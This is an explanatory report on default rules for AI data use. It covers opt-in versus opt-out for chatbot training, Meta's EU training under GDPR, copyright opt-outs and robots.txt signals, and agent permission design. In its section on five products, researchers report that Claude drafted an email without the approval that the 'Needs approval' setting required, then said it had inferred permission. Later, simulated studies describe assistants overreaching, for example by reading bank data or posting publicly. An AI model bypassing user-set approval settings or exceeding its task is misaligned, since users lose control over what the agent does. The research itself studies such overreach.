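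Human review adds to the risk. Google asks users not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see, and it keeps reviewed chats for up to three years even if the user deletes them. OpenAI and Microsoft give similar warnings. These warnings are sensible, but they rely on people to recognise a sensitive chat before typing it, and people often turn to a chatbot because they have a sensitive question.

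Finally, a refusal is easier to reverse than training. This favours asking first, though how strongly depends on what the chats contain.

Giving one product several defaults would resolve part of the disagreement. Google already separates transcripts from recordings, and Microsoft separates chats from files. King and colleagues found that Google trained on teenagers' chats only if they opted in, while Meta and OpenAI accepted teenagers and described no separate rule for them. A company could train by default on requests for spreadsheet formulas but ask before using a chat about health. It would need software to tell the two apart, and each mistake would put a chat under the wrong rule.

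### Meta in the European Union

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for using personal data, and the basis it picks largely determines the default. If it relies on consent, it can use people's data only after they actively agree. If it relies on "legitimate interests", it may go ahead without asking, provided that it needs the data for a lawful purpose and that people's rights and interests don't outweigh its own. People can then object, but the company may use the data of anyone who doesn't.

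Meta chose the second route, as its *Bringing Generative AI Experiences to People in Europe* explains. Google also relies on legitimate interests to train on Gemini chats in Europe, but on consent for audio and live recordings. Meta's plan reached further than most. According to BGR, it covered public posts and comments by adults in the EU as well as their conversations with Meta AI. Many of those people had written the posts years before Meta had a chatbot.

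Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads the supervision of Meta because the company has its European headquarters there. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) sets out what happened:

- In March 2024 Meta told the regulator about its plan, and in June it paused the plan after the regulator raised concerns.
- In September the regulator asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, for a formal opinion. The board issued general criteria in December.
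- Meta revised its plan and set 27 May 2025 as the date to start training.

In a 2024 email to users, which 9to5Mac published, Meta said that they had a right to object and that an objection would apply from then on "if" Meta honoured it. That condition reflects the GDPR's general rule, under which an objection is a request that people make on grounds relating to their own situation and that a company with compelling reasons can refuse.

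By 2025 the Irish regulator had obtained a simpler in-app objection form, a longer notice period and new notices to all users. Meta had also improved its filtering and its removal of identifying details. People could also keep posts out of training by making them private. Almost all the changes that directly affected users concerned the altering rule, which governs how people opt out, and Meta's default of using their posts unless they objected did not change.

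The regulator described the changes as significant but did not formally declare the training lawful. It ordered Meta to report on how well the safeguards worked and expected the report in October 2025.

The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent order to stop Meta's training, and on 23 May 2025 the court refused. Its preliminary view was that Meta had a legitimate interest and no equally effective but milder way to pursue it. In weighing that interest against users' rights, the court counted in Meta's favour that the posts were already public and that users could object or make them private. Because these were urgent proceedings, the court did not finally settle whether the training was lawful.

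The court's reasoning depends heavily on users' right to object. If users don't know about the training, that right does little to protect them, and the balance of interests looks less favourable to Meta.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, still subject to the balancing test. The amendment would also give people an unconditional right to object. Companies could still use a person's data unless that person objected, but they could no longer weigh the person's reasons for objecting.

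### What users told a campaign group

The privacy group noyb, which brings legal cases against technology companies, commissioned the Gallup Institute to survey 1,000 Meta users in Germany. Of these users, 7% wanted Meta to use their data for AI training, 27% had not heard of the plan, and the other 66% had heard of it and did not want it (noyb, 2025). About 40% of Instagram users remembered the notice in the app, and 39% of Facebook users remembered the email.

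noyb had already sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter and was considering a class action, so it had an interest in the result. That doesn't make the answers false, but the sponsor of a survey usually influences the questions and chooses the headline. "Do you want this?" is also a demanding test for a company to pass, because someone who hardly cares will probably not say yes.

Some of noyb's conclusions go too far. It infers that fewer than half of users saw a warning, but the survey measured what people remembered, and people forget emails. It also estimates that 68.5 million Europeans never heard of the plan. That figure is 25% of Meta's 274 million EU users, not 27%, and to reach it noyb assumes that the rest of the EU resembles Germany.

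The survey matters legally because the balancing test considers what users can reasonably expect. The 27% is more relevant to that than the 7%, because users can expect a practice they dislike but can hardly expect a plan they have never heard of. Notice also reached younger people less well. Only 21% of respondents aged 16 to 30 remembered hearing from Meta, compared with 48% of those over 60.

### Putting the survey into the cost model

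The cost model's first example assumed that one user in ten would refuse. The survey suggests a far higher share, but the exact share depends on how the 27% would answer if someone explained the plan to them. The table covers three possible shares and three values of *h*, a refuser's loss. As before, a willing person loses 1 when the company leaves her data out, stickiness is 0.8, and the loss from switching is 0.5.

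| If asked, the 27% would | Share refusing | Opt-in | Opt-out, *h* = 0.2 | Opt-out, *h* = 2 | Opt-out, *h* = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All accept | 66% | 0.31 | 0.17 | 1.12 | 6.40 |
| Split like everyone else | 90% | 0.09 | 0.24 | 1.54 | 8.77 |
| All refuse | 93% | 0.06 | 0.24 | 1.58 | 9.02 |

Opt-out burdens users less than opt-in only in the row where everyone who hadn't heard of the plan turns out to be happy with it, and only if the harm is tiny (*h* below about 0.45). In the other two rows, opt-in is better whatever the harm, because so many people would have to make the effort to opt out.

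Opt-out is easier to defend if many of the people who said they didn't want the training would not really mind it. Suppose that two-thirds of the 66% are indifferent and lose nothing either way, that the remaining third would refuse, and that all of the 27% would accept. Opt-in is then better only if *h* exceeds about 1.6. A defender of opt-out can therefore accept noyb's figures and still win the argument if refusers mostly feel mild annoyance, but not if they could lose a job or a friendship over their posts or chats.

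These figures leave out *g*, the value of one person's data to everybody else, which is the main benefit companies claim. With stickiness at 0.8, opt-out brings in data from 80 more people in every 100 than opt-in. In the row where the 27% all accept, opt-out is the better rule if *g* is above about 1 when *h* is 2, or above 7.6 when *h* is 12. In the row where they split like everyone else, those thresholds rise to 1.8 and 10.9, respectively.

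The companies' best argument is therefore the one that depends most on how much harm is assumed. If training does little harm to people who would refuse it, a modest public benefit could justify an opt-out default even though they are the majority. For sensitive data, the benefit would have to be many times larger. OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon describe this benefit but don't quantify it. They could estimate it by training one model with users' chats and one without, then comparing how well each serves people who contributed no chats.

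The share of people who refuse also depends on what the company wants and how it asks. *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) reports two experiments with the ultimatum game, in which a player decides whether to accept a proposed division of money. In the first, some participants could choose whether their decisions would help train an AI for future participants, and some could read an explanation of how the training would work. Most of those given the choice opted in, and most of those offered the explanation didn't read it.

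Choices in a short game are much less personal than years of family photographs, so this result doesn't contradict noyb's 7%. But it shows that many people can agree under an opt-in default without understanding much about what they agreed to. A fuller explanation, the usual remedy, may not help, because people in Treiman and colleagues' second experiment spent about as long on a detailed explanation as on a brief one.

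The experiment also complicates the argument about volunteers, because explaining the training may change how people behave. Participants who opted in without reading the explanation played much like those who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. The readers may have differed from the start, since they chose to read. But if the explanation changed their play, perhaps because they wanted to teach the AI to be fair, a company that informs its users well will collect different data from one that doesn't. A chatbot user who understands training might leave out her symptoms, or write with the future model in mind. The company would need to record which users had read the explanation, or it could mistake a change in what people are willing to reveal for a change in what they need.

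## Setting the default for published works

A chatbot company can show its training rule to its users because they have accounts. But developers also train models on books, news articles, photographs and web pages, and most of the people who made these have no account or contract with the developer. For example, a retired teacher may have run a website about local birds for 15 years. A crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically, can copy the whole site in minutes. The developer has no settings page to show her and probably doesn't know her name. She may never learn about the copying, because its only trace is a few lines in a server log that she doesn't read.

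Opt-in and opt-out defaults both work less well for a writer whose work is published online than for a chatbot user. Under opt-in, a chatbot company can ask its users with one extra screen, but a developer training on published work would have to find the writer first. An opt-out default helps her only if she learns that there is something to opt out of. She also may not control the setting. If she writes for a newspaper's website, only the newspaper can change the site's instructions to crawlers.

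Copyright normally starts at no. In the EU, authors have the exclusive right to allow or forbid copying, and training usually requires copying a work into a dataset, as Verfassungsblog (2025) explains. Silence therefore counts as refusal unless an exception applies. (Privacy law's right to object is separate, and belongs to the people a text describes, whoever owns the text.)

### The European rule

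Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive reverses that starting point in four steps:

1. The developer must have lawful access to the work.
2. It may then copy the work, without asking, for text and data mining. The directive defines this as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns and trends.
3. The owner can take the work out of the exception by expressly reserving it. For material online, the usual way is a machine-readable reservation.
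4. To use a reserved work, the developer needs a licence, which the owner can refuse or charge for.

This is an opt-out default, and step 3 is its altering rule. A separate exception for scientific research by universities and similar bodies has no such step, so owners cannot opt out of it.

The directive is older than ChatGPT, and lawyers have argued over whether "mining" includes training a model that writes text. The question reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, when Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news sites, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the judges, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. According to the court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he thinks the exception generally permits training.

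The opinion is weaker authority than that summary suggests. In *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, Szpunar (2026) advised the judges not to answer the training questions, because nothing showed that Google had trained on Like Company's articles. He answered them only for completeness and warned that some of his views on such hypothetical matters are provisional. The opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule.

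In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine songs, and that the exception did not cover the copies stored in the models. A month later an appeal court in Hamburg ruled against a photographer whose picture was in LAION, a public dataset for training image models. The photo agency's website had prohibited automated use in ordinary English, but the photographer had not shown that software in 2021 could act on such a sentence.

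Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EuGH-Gutachten* that Szpunar accepts as machine-readable both robots.txt, a file of instructions to crawlers, and Google-Extended, the name that sites use in that file to refuse training by Google. He would even accept a sentence in a site's terms of use if current crawlers can reliably understand it. What counts as machine-readable may therefore change as machines improve. Language models read terms of use rather well, so a sentence that would not have qualified in 2021 might qualify now, which would help owners who can't write a configuration file.

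A reservation against training doesn't determine what a chatbot may do when it fetches an article to answer a question. Szpunar would treat that use separately. In his view, Google's chatbot can report the facts, but Google may infringe the publisher's right if the answer follows the article's wording so closely that the reader no longer needs the original.

The EU's AI Act also requires companies that offer general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and respecting reservations, and to publish a summary of their training data. A voluntary code of practice adds detail. Its signatories promise to follow robots.txt, protocols from standards bodies, and other widely used protocols generally agreed on in EU-level discussions.

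That agreement has been hard to reach. *Copyright & AI* (De Champris, 2026), an article on a technology trade association's site, reports that participants at a European Commission workshop in June 2026 disagreed about seven candidate protocols, and that the Commission postponed the next workshop. De Champris objects that the Commission left out technology trade associations, and considers none of the seven protocols fit for purpose. The industry has an interest in a short list, since its members would have to check every protocol on it, but owners would also benefit from one signal that everybody recognises.

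### The United States

American law has no equivalent of Article 4. A court decides afterward whether copying was "fair use", weighing its purpose, the nature of the work, how much was copied, and the effect on the work's market. If training is fair use, the developer needs no permission, and an owner's reservation doesn't by itself change that. If it isn't, the developer needs permission, which an owner's silence doesn't give. The American dispute is therefore between a rule that owners cannot opt out of and an opt-in default, and Europe's opt-out rule falls between them.

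The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, issued the first appellate ruling on the question on 29 September 2026, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. ROSS Intelligence had built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. According to the court's opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), ROSS trained it on about 25,000 memos written by a contractor. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages from judgments, labelled by how well they answered it. The drafters wrote the questions using thousands of Westlaw's headnotes, which are editors' short summaries of points of law. The trial judge compared 2,830 headnotes with the questions and the judgments, and found that no reasonable juror could deny copying for 2,243 of them.

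ROSS's search engine showed customers only passages from judgments, which nobody owns, and never the headnotes. The Third Circuit still held that ROSS's use of the headnotes was not fair, because ROSS aimed to compete directly with Westlaw and used them for a highly similar purpose. A developer can therefore lose a copyright case over its training data even if its product outputs nothing protected.

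The ruling's reach is uncertain. Westlaw's owner could point to a direct rival and to law firms that had switched, which few authors can do. The court also noted that ROSS's system was not generative AI, though Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect others to test the reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately. Commentators have taken predictable sides. Madigan (2026), writing for a rightsholders' group, treats the ruling as a warning to generative AI defendants in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance, which favours wide access to knowledge, calls it a disservice to fair use in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026).

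Proof of market harm seems to matter a great deal. In April 2026 the same court found that UpCodes, a searchable database of building codes, had probably made fair use of technical standards that it republished word for word. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* attributes the result to the standards body's failure to prove that UpCodes had taken its market. Two lower courts also found fair use in generative AI cases in 2025, but in one, brought by authors against Meta, the judge stressed that the authors had offered little evidence of market harm. The bird-watcher would struggle to prove such harm, since nobody pays for her site.

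### The United Kingdom

British law lets people mine works without permission only for non-commercial research, so commercial training requires permission by default. The government consulted on four options: leaving the law unchanged, requiring licences in all cases, creating a broad exception with no opt-out, and creating an exception with an opt-out and transparency measures. LexBlog notes that the government preferred the last option at the time.

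Of about 11,500 respondents, 88% wanted developers to need a licence in every case, according to Screen Daily, and only 3% backed the opt-out, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI*. People chose whether to respond, and those with copyrights to defend had more reason to, so these figures don't measure what all British authors want. On 18 March 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the government "no longer has a preferred option".

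The March report left open a return to the opt-out. Osborne Clarke's *Opted out* (2026) says that all options remain open while the government gathers more information on transparency, licensing and enforcement, and Lewis Silkin's *Unfinished works* (2026) notes that a House of Lords committee had urged ministers to rule out the opt-out. The delay prolongs legal uncertainty, which respondents told the government was already hurting the licensing market, presumably because developers are slow to pay for something that may soon be free.

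A national default also has limited reach when developers can train in other countries. Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over an image model, but dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court rejected most of the remaining claims.

### How a website says no

A robots.txt entry usually takes two lines, one naming a crawler (OpenAI's is GPTBot) and one listing the pages it should not fetch. Site owners have to know each crawler's name, and a new crawler may need a new entry. The file applies only to the site that hosts it, so it does not cover a photograph that somebody copies to another site. A label inside the image file is copied with the image, but De Champris objects that people can alter such labels, that websites routinely strip them, and that the labels cannot reliably show who owns a picture.

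Robots.txt also cannot stop a crawler, which can read the file and ignore it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, is working on a common vocabulary for preferences about AI, but not on a way to enforce them. By its March 2026 meeting, the working group had failed to agree on a draft and was cutting the contentious terms. The August version, *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), still carries a warning that its contents do not reflect consensus. A companion draft on attaching the preferences to web pages had expired by July, according to the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*. Companies may settle the matter sooner. Cornelißen reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to respect a joint robots.txt signal against training.

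Cloudflare, which handles traffic between many websites and their visitors, can refuse a crawler's connection. In July 2025 it began blocking known AI crawlers on new customers' sites unless the owner allows them. A European site owner who does nothing may therefore be covered by an opt-in rule on Cloudflare's network and an opt-out rule in law.

It is unclear whether Cloudflare's default counts as a reservation. Article 4 requires owners to reserve their works expressly, and an owner who never touched the setting may not have done so. The block might still protect her. On Szpunar's reading, developers must not get around technical protections to reach training material, so a crawler that evaded the block could fail the test of lawful access even without a reservation.

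### What a missing signal shows

IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, checks how publishers use these signals. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* covers about 500 publishers and gives the share that ban each crawler from the whole site in robots.txt:

| Name in robots.txt | Operator | Publishers blocking it |
|---|---|---|
| CCBot | Common Crawl, a public web archive | 41.3% |
| GPTBot | OpenAI | 38.1% |
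| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | 37.5% |
| Google-Extended | Google | 29.9% |
| bingbot | Microsoft | 1.2% |

About half of the publishers (50.9%) block none of the 63 crawlers that IPTC tracks, while 24.2% block more than 20. Of the publishers that block OpenAI's crawler, 86% also block Anthropic's, but only 4% publish a site-wide file under TDMRep, a protocol for opting works out of the European exception for text and data mining. A developer that checked only for TDMRep files would miss nearly all of these refusals.

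The half of publishers that IPTC counts as blocking nothing have not necessarily agreed to training. IPTC doesn't count firewalls or plain-language statements in terms of use, and it treats a publisher that closes only its archive as blocking nothing. Others may have sold a licence, may want chatbots to mention them, or may never have considered the matter. Many publishers also have technical staff, and the share of hobbyists who have edited a robots.txt file is probably much smaller, whatever they think of AI.

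A signal doesn't always mean that the owner objects to training, either. Some owners block crawlers to save bandwidth, and 24.8% of publishers block ChatGPT-User, which OpenAI uses to fetch pages at a user's request, not to collect training data. IPTC's figures also can't show how sticky the European default is, because IPTC checked publishers' settings but didn't ask what they wanted.

### Clearing a million works

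Critics of opt-in usually argue that licensing many small works costs more than the works are worth, while critics of opt-out argue that it leaves the task of opting out to the people who know the least about it. Hypothetical figures illustrate how much each objection matters.

Suppose a developer wants a million works from 200,000 owners, with five each. Each work is worth £5 to the developer, but finding its owner and agreeing terms costs £30 in staff time. Clearing every work individually would cost the developer £30 million. If every owner placed a reservation instead, at £10 per owner in time and trouble, the total cost to owners would be £2 million.

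That comparison exaggerates the case against opt-in, because developers would leave the works out rather than spend £30 to get £5. If 40% of owners would have agreed, the real loss is the value of their 400,000 works, or £2 million.

The comparison also understates the cost of opt-out. Suppose only half of the 120,000 owners who object know that they can reserve their works. Those owners spend £600,000 on reserving them, and the developer uses the other half's 300,000 works against their wishes. If each such use costs the owner £3, opt-out costs £1.5 million in total and is the better rule. Above about £4.67 a work, opt-in is better, even though no works are licensed under it.

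Either rule could work better than this. Under opt-in, owners could join a collective body that licenses all its members' works in one deal. Suppose three-quarters of the willing owners join, at £4 each, and the body spends 50p per work. Under opt-out, one signal that every developer recognises might cut the cost of a reservation to £2, and disclosing training data might raise the share of objectors who know about the rule to 90%.

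| Arrangement | Cost before harm | Works used against owners' wishes | Total if harm is £3 a work | Total if harm is £15 a work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in, one by one | £2,000,000 | 0 | £2,000,000 | £2,000,000 |
| Opt-out, half know | £600,000 | 300,000 | £1,500,000 | £5,100,000 |
| Opt-in, collective licence | £890,000 | 0 | £890,000 | £890,000 |
| Opt-out, one signal and disclosure | £216,000 | 60,000 | £396,000 | £1,116,000 |

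If a collective licence is available, the present kind of opt-out is the better rule only when the harm is below about £1 a work. The improved opt-out is better than the collective licence until the harm reaches about £11. Like the earlier cost model, these figures leave out the £5 the developer gains from each work it uses against the owner's wishes. Including it would raise each threshold by £5. The comparison also depends on the number of developers, because each would have to repeat the £30 search, whereas one reservation could apply to all of them if they recognise the same signal.

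### Collective licences and disclosure in practice

Collective licensing is common in music, but photographers, bloggers and amateur bird-watchers may have no licensing organisation to join. The EU directive also lets countries extend a collective licence to owners who never joined, provided they can opt out. This removes the need to find each owner, but owners who object must again opt out, though those who stay silent may be paid.

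A Belgian law goes further for authors and performers who have signed their rights over to a producer. They keep a right to payment from streaming services and similar platforms. They cannot waive this right, and collective bodies enforce it for them. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026) reports the Advocate General's view that EU law allows this in principle, though he objects to some details and thinks creators must remain free to let others use their work for free. The case isn't about AI training. A similar right for training would compensate people whose main complaint is lost income, but it wouldn't help those who don't want models trained on their work at any price.

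A reservation is also supposed to give owners bargaining power, since the developer must then get a licence from them. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) doubts that it does. He writes that Szpunar's opinion depends on publishers being able to bargain with companies like Google, and that no competition authority has found that they can. A large newspaper might get a developer to meet with it, but for the bird-watcher, a reservation means only that developers leave her site out, which is enough if that is what she wants.

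Under an opt-out, disclosure has to alert owners to the copying and let them check that a developer respected their reservation. Such checks are hard to make. Like Company, for example, could not show that Google had trained on its articles at all. Szpunar points owners to the training-data summary that the AI Act requires. But under the Commission's template, large developers have to list only the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, measured by the amount of content. Big publishers will probably be listed, but most small sites, whose owners are the least likely to know about the rule, won't be.

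The developer also publishes the summary when it releases the model, too late for a reservation to affect anything but later training. Before training, a developer could instead publish a searchable list of every site it has collected, wait perhaps 60 days, and delete the sites whose owners object. The bird-watcher would still have to hear about the list, but she could then look up her site's address to find out whether it had been collected.

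## Setting an agent's permissions before it starts

A website's reservation against training settles one question, whether a developer may train on its pages. An agent's permissions have to cover many kinds of action, and the user usually sets them before she knows which ones the agent will try. She can limit a permission in at least five ways:

- the tool (search the mail, but don't send any)
- the data (newsletters, but not letters from the bank)
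- the recipient (my sister, but nobody else)
- the amount (up to £40, or up to 50 files)
- the time (this task only, or the next 30 minutes)

"Access to email" leaves nearly all of this open, and what it covers can grow. Tom's Guide's *Claude can now send Gmail emails* reports that Claude's Gmail connection gained the ability to send messages. Someone who grants "access to email" and means only finding and summarising messages now permits more than she intends, because the phrase also covers sending them.

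Whoever sets an agent's permissions also needs a default for tools that don't exist yet. According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, some apps let administrators control individual actions, and ChatGPT does not automatically gain new actions in those apps when the outside service approves them. Future AGI, a smaller vendor, chose the opposite default. *Choose connector tools* warns that each time the company's software looks up a connector's tools, it switches them all on and erases the customer's earlier restrictions. Logging in again can trigger this.

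A separate rule for every tool can leave users with too many settings. Rentman, whose software keeps records of equipment, crews and invoices, gives Claude 55 tools, each with its own setting. A user with ten such connections would have 550 settings to choose, many of them for tools she has never heard of. These settings would still be too broad, because a rule for "send message" treats a note to her sister and an announcement to every customer alike. In *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a user on OpenAI's forum asked to be able to allow one kind of update, on selected pages, or for the next 30 minutes.

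Another approach is to group tools by what they can do to the user. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built software in which one rule for "delete something" covers every tool that deletes. A language model labels each tool based on its name, description and input format. On 100 tools that Yan had not used to refine the model's instructions, the model's main label agreed with human judges 90% of the time, and its full set of labels 69% of the time. When Yan simulated "never" rules on the labelled tools, the software missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Yan deliberately included difficult tools, so the error rate on ordinary ones may be lower, but Yan concludes that the labels are not reliable enough to be the only safeguard.

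### From a wish to an enforced rule

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 systems, nearly all from research papers, that tailor an agent's permissions to the individual user. They divide the work into three stages. A user who wants her passport number to go only to airlines would pass through them like this:

1. She states her wish. Six of the systems accept ordinary sentences, five offer a short list such as "always", "once" and "never", and three use labels that mark data as private or public. Two accept structured rules and one accepts program code. Five don't ask her at all. (One system appears twice, because it offers both sentences and a list.)
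2. The system derives an internal rule. It may use her choice exactly as she made it, convert it by a fixed procedure, have a model translate her sentence, or have a model guess the rule from her task.
3. Something enforces the rule when the agent acts. In 12 of the systems, ordinary code or the user makes the check, so the result doesn't depend on a model's judgment. Most of the others rely on a model, either to judge each action or to write the code that does.

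Users can easily write a permission as an ordinary sentence, but a model might treat a travel agency as one of the "airlines" it covers. Choosing permissions from a short list avoids the need for interpretation, but the list probably has no option for airlines. Michael and Roesner looked for systems that demand little effort from users, state rules in a mathematically precise form, and enforce them predictably. None of the 21 systems fully achieves all three. PRUDENTIA, one of the two that come closest, fails to keep user effort low because it requires the user to make decisions too often.

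### Five products in the middle of 2026

Michael and Roesner also tested Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex (OpenAI's programming agent), and ChatGPT's chat and agent modes in late May and early June 2026. They opened new accounts, connected a test Gmail account or a folder, and tried the same tasks under each available setting.

ChatGPT's chat mode prompted the user for approval before every action that had a permission setting, with no apparent way to approve anything in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a browser on a remote computer, had no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail without prompting the user. Codex prompted the user for approval by default. A user could turn on automated review instead, but only for all tools in a session at once.

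They set email draft creation in Claude to "Needs approval" and asked for an email. Claude created the draft without asking. The browser's log showed that the request carried the tag "approvalRequired: false", and when they asked why, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from their prompt. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. At the time, the only way they found to prevent it was to cut off the tool altogether.

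An unwanted draft does little harm, and they had asked for the email. But the setting seems to have meant "needs approval unless the request implies it", which differs from its label. If the tool that trashes messages worked the same way, a user who typed "clean up my inbox" might get no prompts, even though she had chosen to approve each deletion. Michael and Roesner did not report testing that case.

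ChatGPT has since gone from asking every time to allowing low-risk actions by default. OpenAI now offers settings that range from asking before every action, including reading, to allowing everything an app supports, and users can choose a different setting for each account on the same app. Anthropic's current instructions for connectors mention a way to make Claude always ask before it uses a particular tool, so users can probably now prevent what Michael and Roesner saw. But they have to know about this option, and the label "Needs approval" sounds as if Claude would always ask anyway.

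The default permissions also depend on where a person uses the product. Anthropic sets every tool in a custom connector to "Ask each time" by default. But according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, new Cowork tasks in the Chrome side panel start with automatic approval, while other new tasks on Enterprise plans start with manual approval. In Codex and the ChatGPT desktop app, OpenAI lets the agent edit files in the current workspace without asking, but the agent must ask before it goes outside the workspace or uses the internet.

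### When people write the rules themselves

Standing permissions should protect people better than prompts do, because people can decide calmly and in advance. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 Americans who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of 18 actions, which involved email, a calendar and a trip to the airport. The day's tasks required 11 of the actions, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

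Yan compared three designs:

- *Approval of every action* (34 people). The assistant asked before all 18 actions.
- *Automated review* (44 people). A model had decided in advance which actions could run. It let eight through and sent ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach.
- *Standing rules* (35 people). Before the day began, each person chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data. This was a forced choice. Five harmless actions, such as looking up travel times, fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

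People with standing rules blocked 40% of overreach, compared with 60% for those who approved every action and 54% for those with automated review. After adjustment, the standing-rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It blocked 14.5 points less than the automated-review group, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Required actions mostly went ahead in all three groups.

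The rules reduced interruptions from 18 prompts to an average of 10.9. They didn't reliably save time, because people needed to write them first. Total time averaged 129 seconds, compared with 142 for approving everything. The saving might grow over weeks of use, since the user writes the rules only once.

The protection was poor mainly because people decided hardly anything in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The 35 people faced 245 cases of overreach between them. "Never" rules stopped 31, "allow" rules let 15 through, and the other 199 led to prompts. People approved 133 of those prompts, which accounted for most of the 148 cases of overreach that ran.

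The group with standing rules also approved a larger share of what it was asked about, for every one of the seven actions:

| Overreach action | Approval of every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
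| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All prompts for overreach | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Sorting could explain part of this gap, since people who would refuse a request may already have set "never", leaving more willing people to answer prompts. But it can't explain all of it. If the 35 people had been as willing overall as those who were asked about every action, they would have approved about 99 of the 245 cases. Even if all 99 had fallen among the 199 prompts, the approval rate would have been 50%, well below the observed 67%. Perhaps people who have written rules feel protected and check less carefully, but Yan's data can't show why they approved so much.

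Approving overreach isn't always a mistake. Yan labels an action overreach when the task did not call for it, but someone offered $12 insurance may still want it. Almost everyone was happy for the assistant to call the airport. Other approvals are harder to explain this way. Yan had asked people about similar actions before the day began, and 56 of the later prompts concerned overreach of a kind that the same person had said the assistant should never do. People approved 24 of those 56 prompts.

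Yan ran the experiment alone, and nobody's money or messages were at stake. The four categories were also broad, so participants may have sensibly chosen "ask" because they had too little detail to decide. Yan assigned the first participants at random but later recruited more people only for the standing-rules group. The result holds without those recruits. Among the 94 people left from the original random sample, standing rules blocked 25 points less overreach than requiring approval for every action, though only 16 of the 94 had standing rules.

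A preselected answer might have helped. None of the required actions involved private data, so a "never" rule for private data would not have blocked any of them, yet only 10 of the 35 people chose one. If "never" had been the default and everybody had kept it, the group would have blocked 54% of overreach instead of 40%. But if the user had wanted her messages summarised, the same default would have blocked that too. Yan suggests showing people, before they choose "ask", which actions they will be asked to approve and how often.

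### Predicting what a user would allow

A system can guess people's rules instead of asking for them. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 Americans to imagine training a personal assistant. For a series of tasks, participants decided whether the assistant could share particular data with particular tools. They could answer yes or no, and either make the answer permanent or have the assistant ask again next time.

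The researchers then tried to predict the permanent answers. Their system gives a language model the person's earlier decisions, along with details such as age and attitude to privacy. It adds guesses based on people who made similar decisions, much as a shop recommends books that similar customers bought.

The predictions were right 85.1% of the time overall, and 94.4% of the time on the 25.9% of requests where the system was most confident. Accuracy was 66.9% for someone with no earlier decisions, and decisions from one to four tasks raised it by 10.8 points.

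People had said yes in 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions, so a system that always guessed yes would be right 69% of the time, slightly more often than Wu and colleagues' system was for a new user. Always guessing yes would also grant every request that people wanted to refuse, so accuracy alone is a poor measure. With a full history, their system wrongly granted 15.2% of the requests that people had refused. It also wrongly refused 87.5% of the requests for payment details that people had allowed. A wrong refusal may only mean that the user sees a prompt, but data sent to the wrong company is hard to get back.

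Wu and colleagues also excluded every answer of "ask me next time". When the task needed the data, only 34% of answers were "always" and 11% "never", so more than half applied only once. The researchers therefore tested the system only on cases where people had made up their minds, and its accuracy on the rest is unknown. Yan's participants similarly avoided permanent rules.

Prediction also copies people's mistakes. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed some piece of data, they shared it 78% of the time. A system that learns from those answers will learn to share too much.

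### What software practitioners allow

People who use agents at work have had more practice. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

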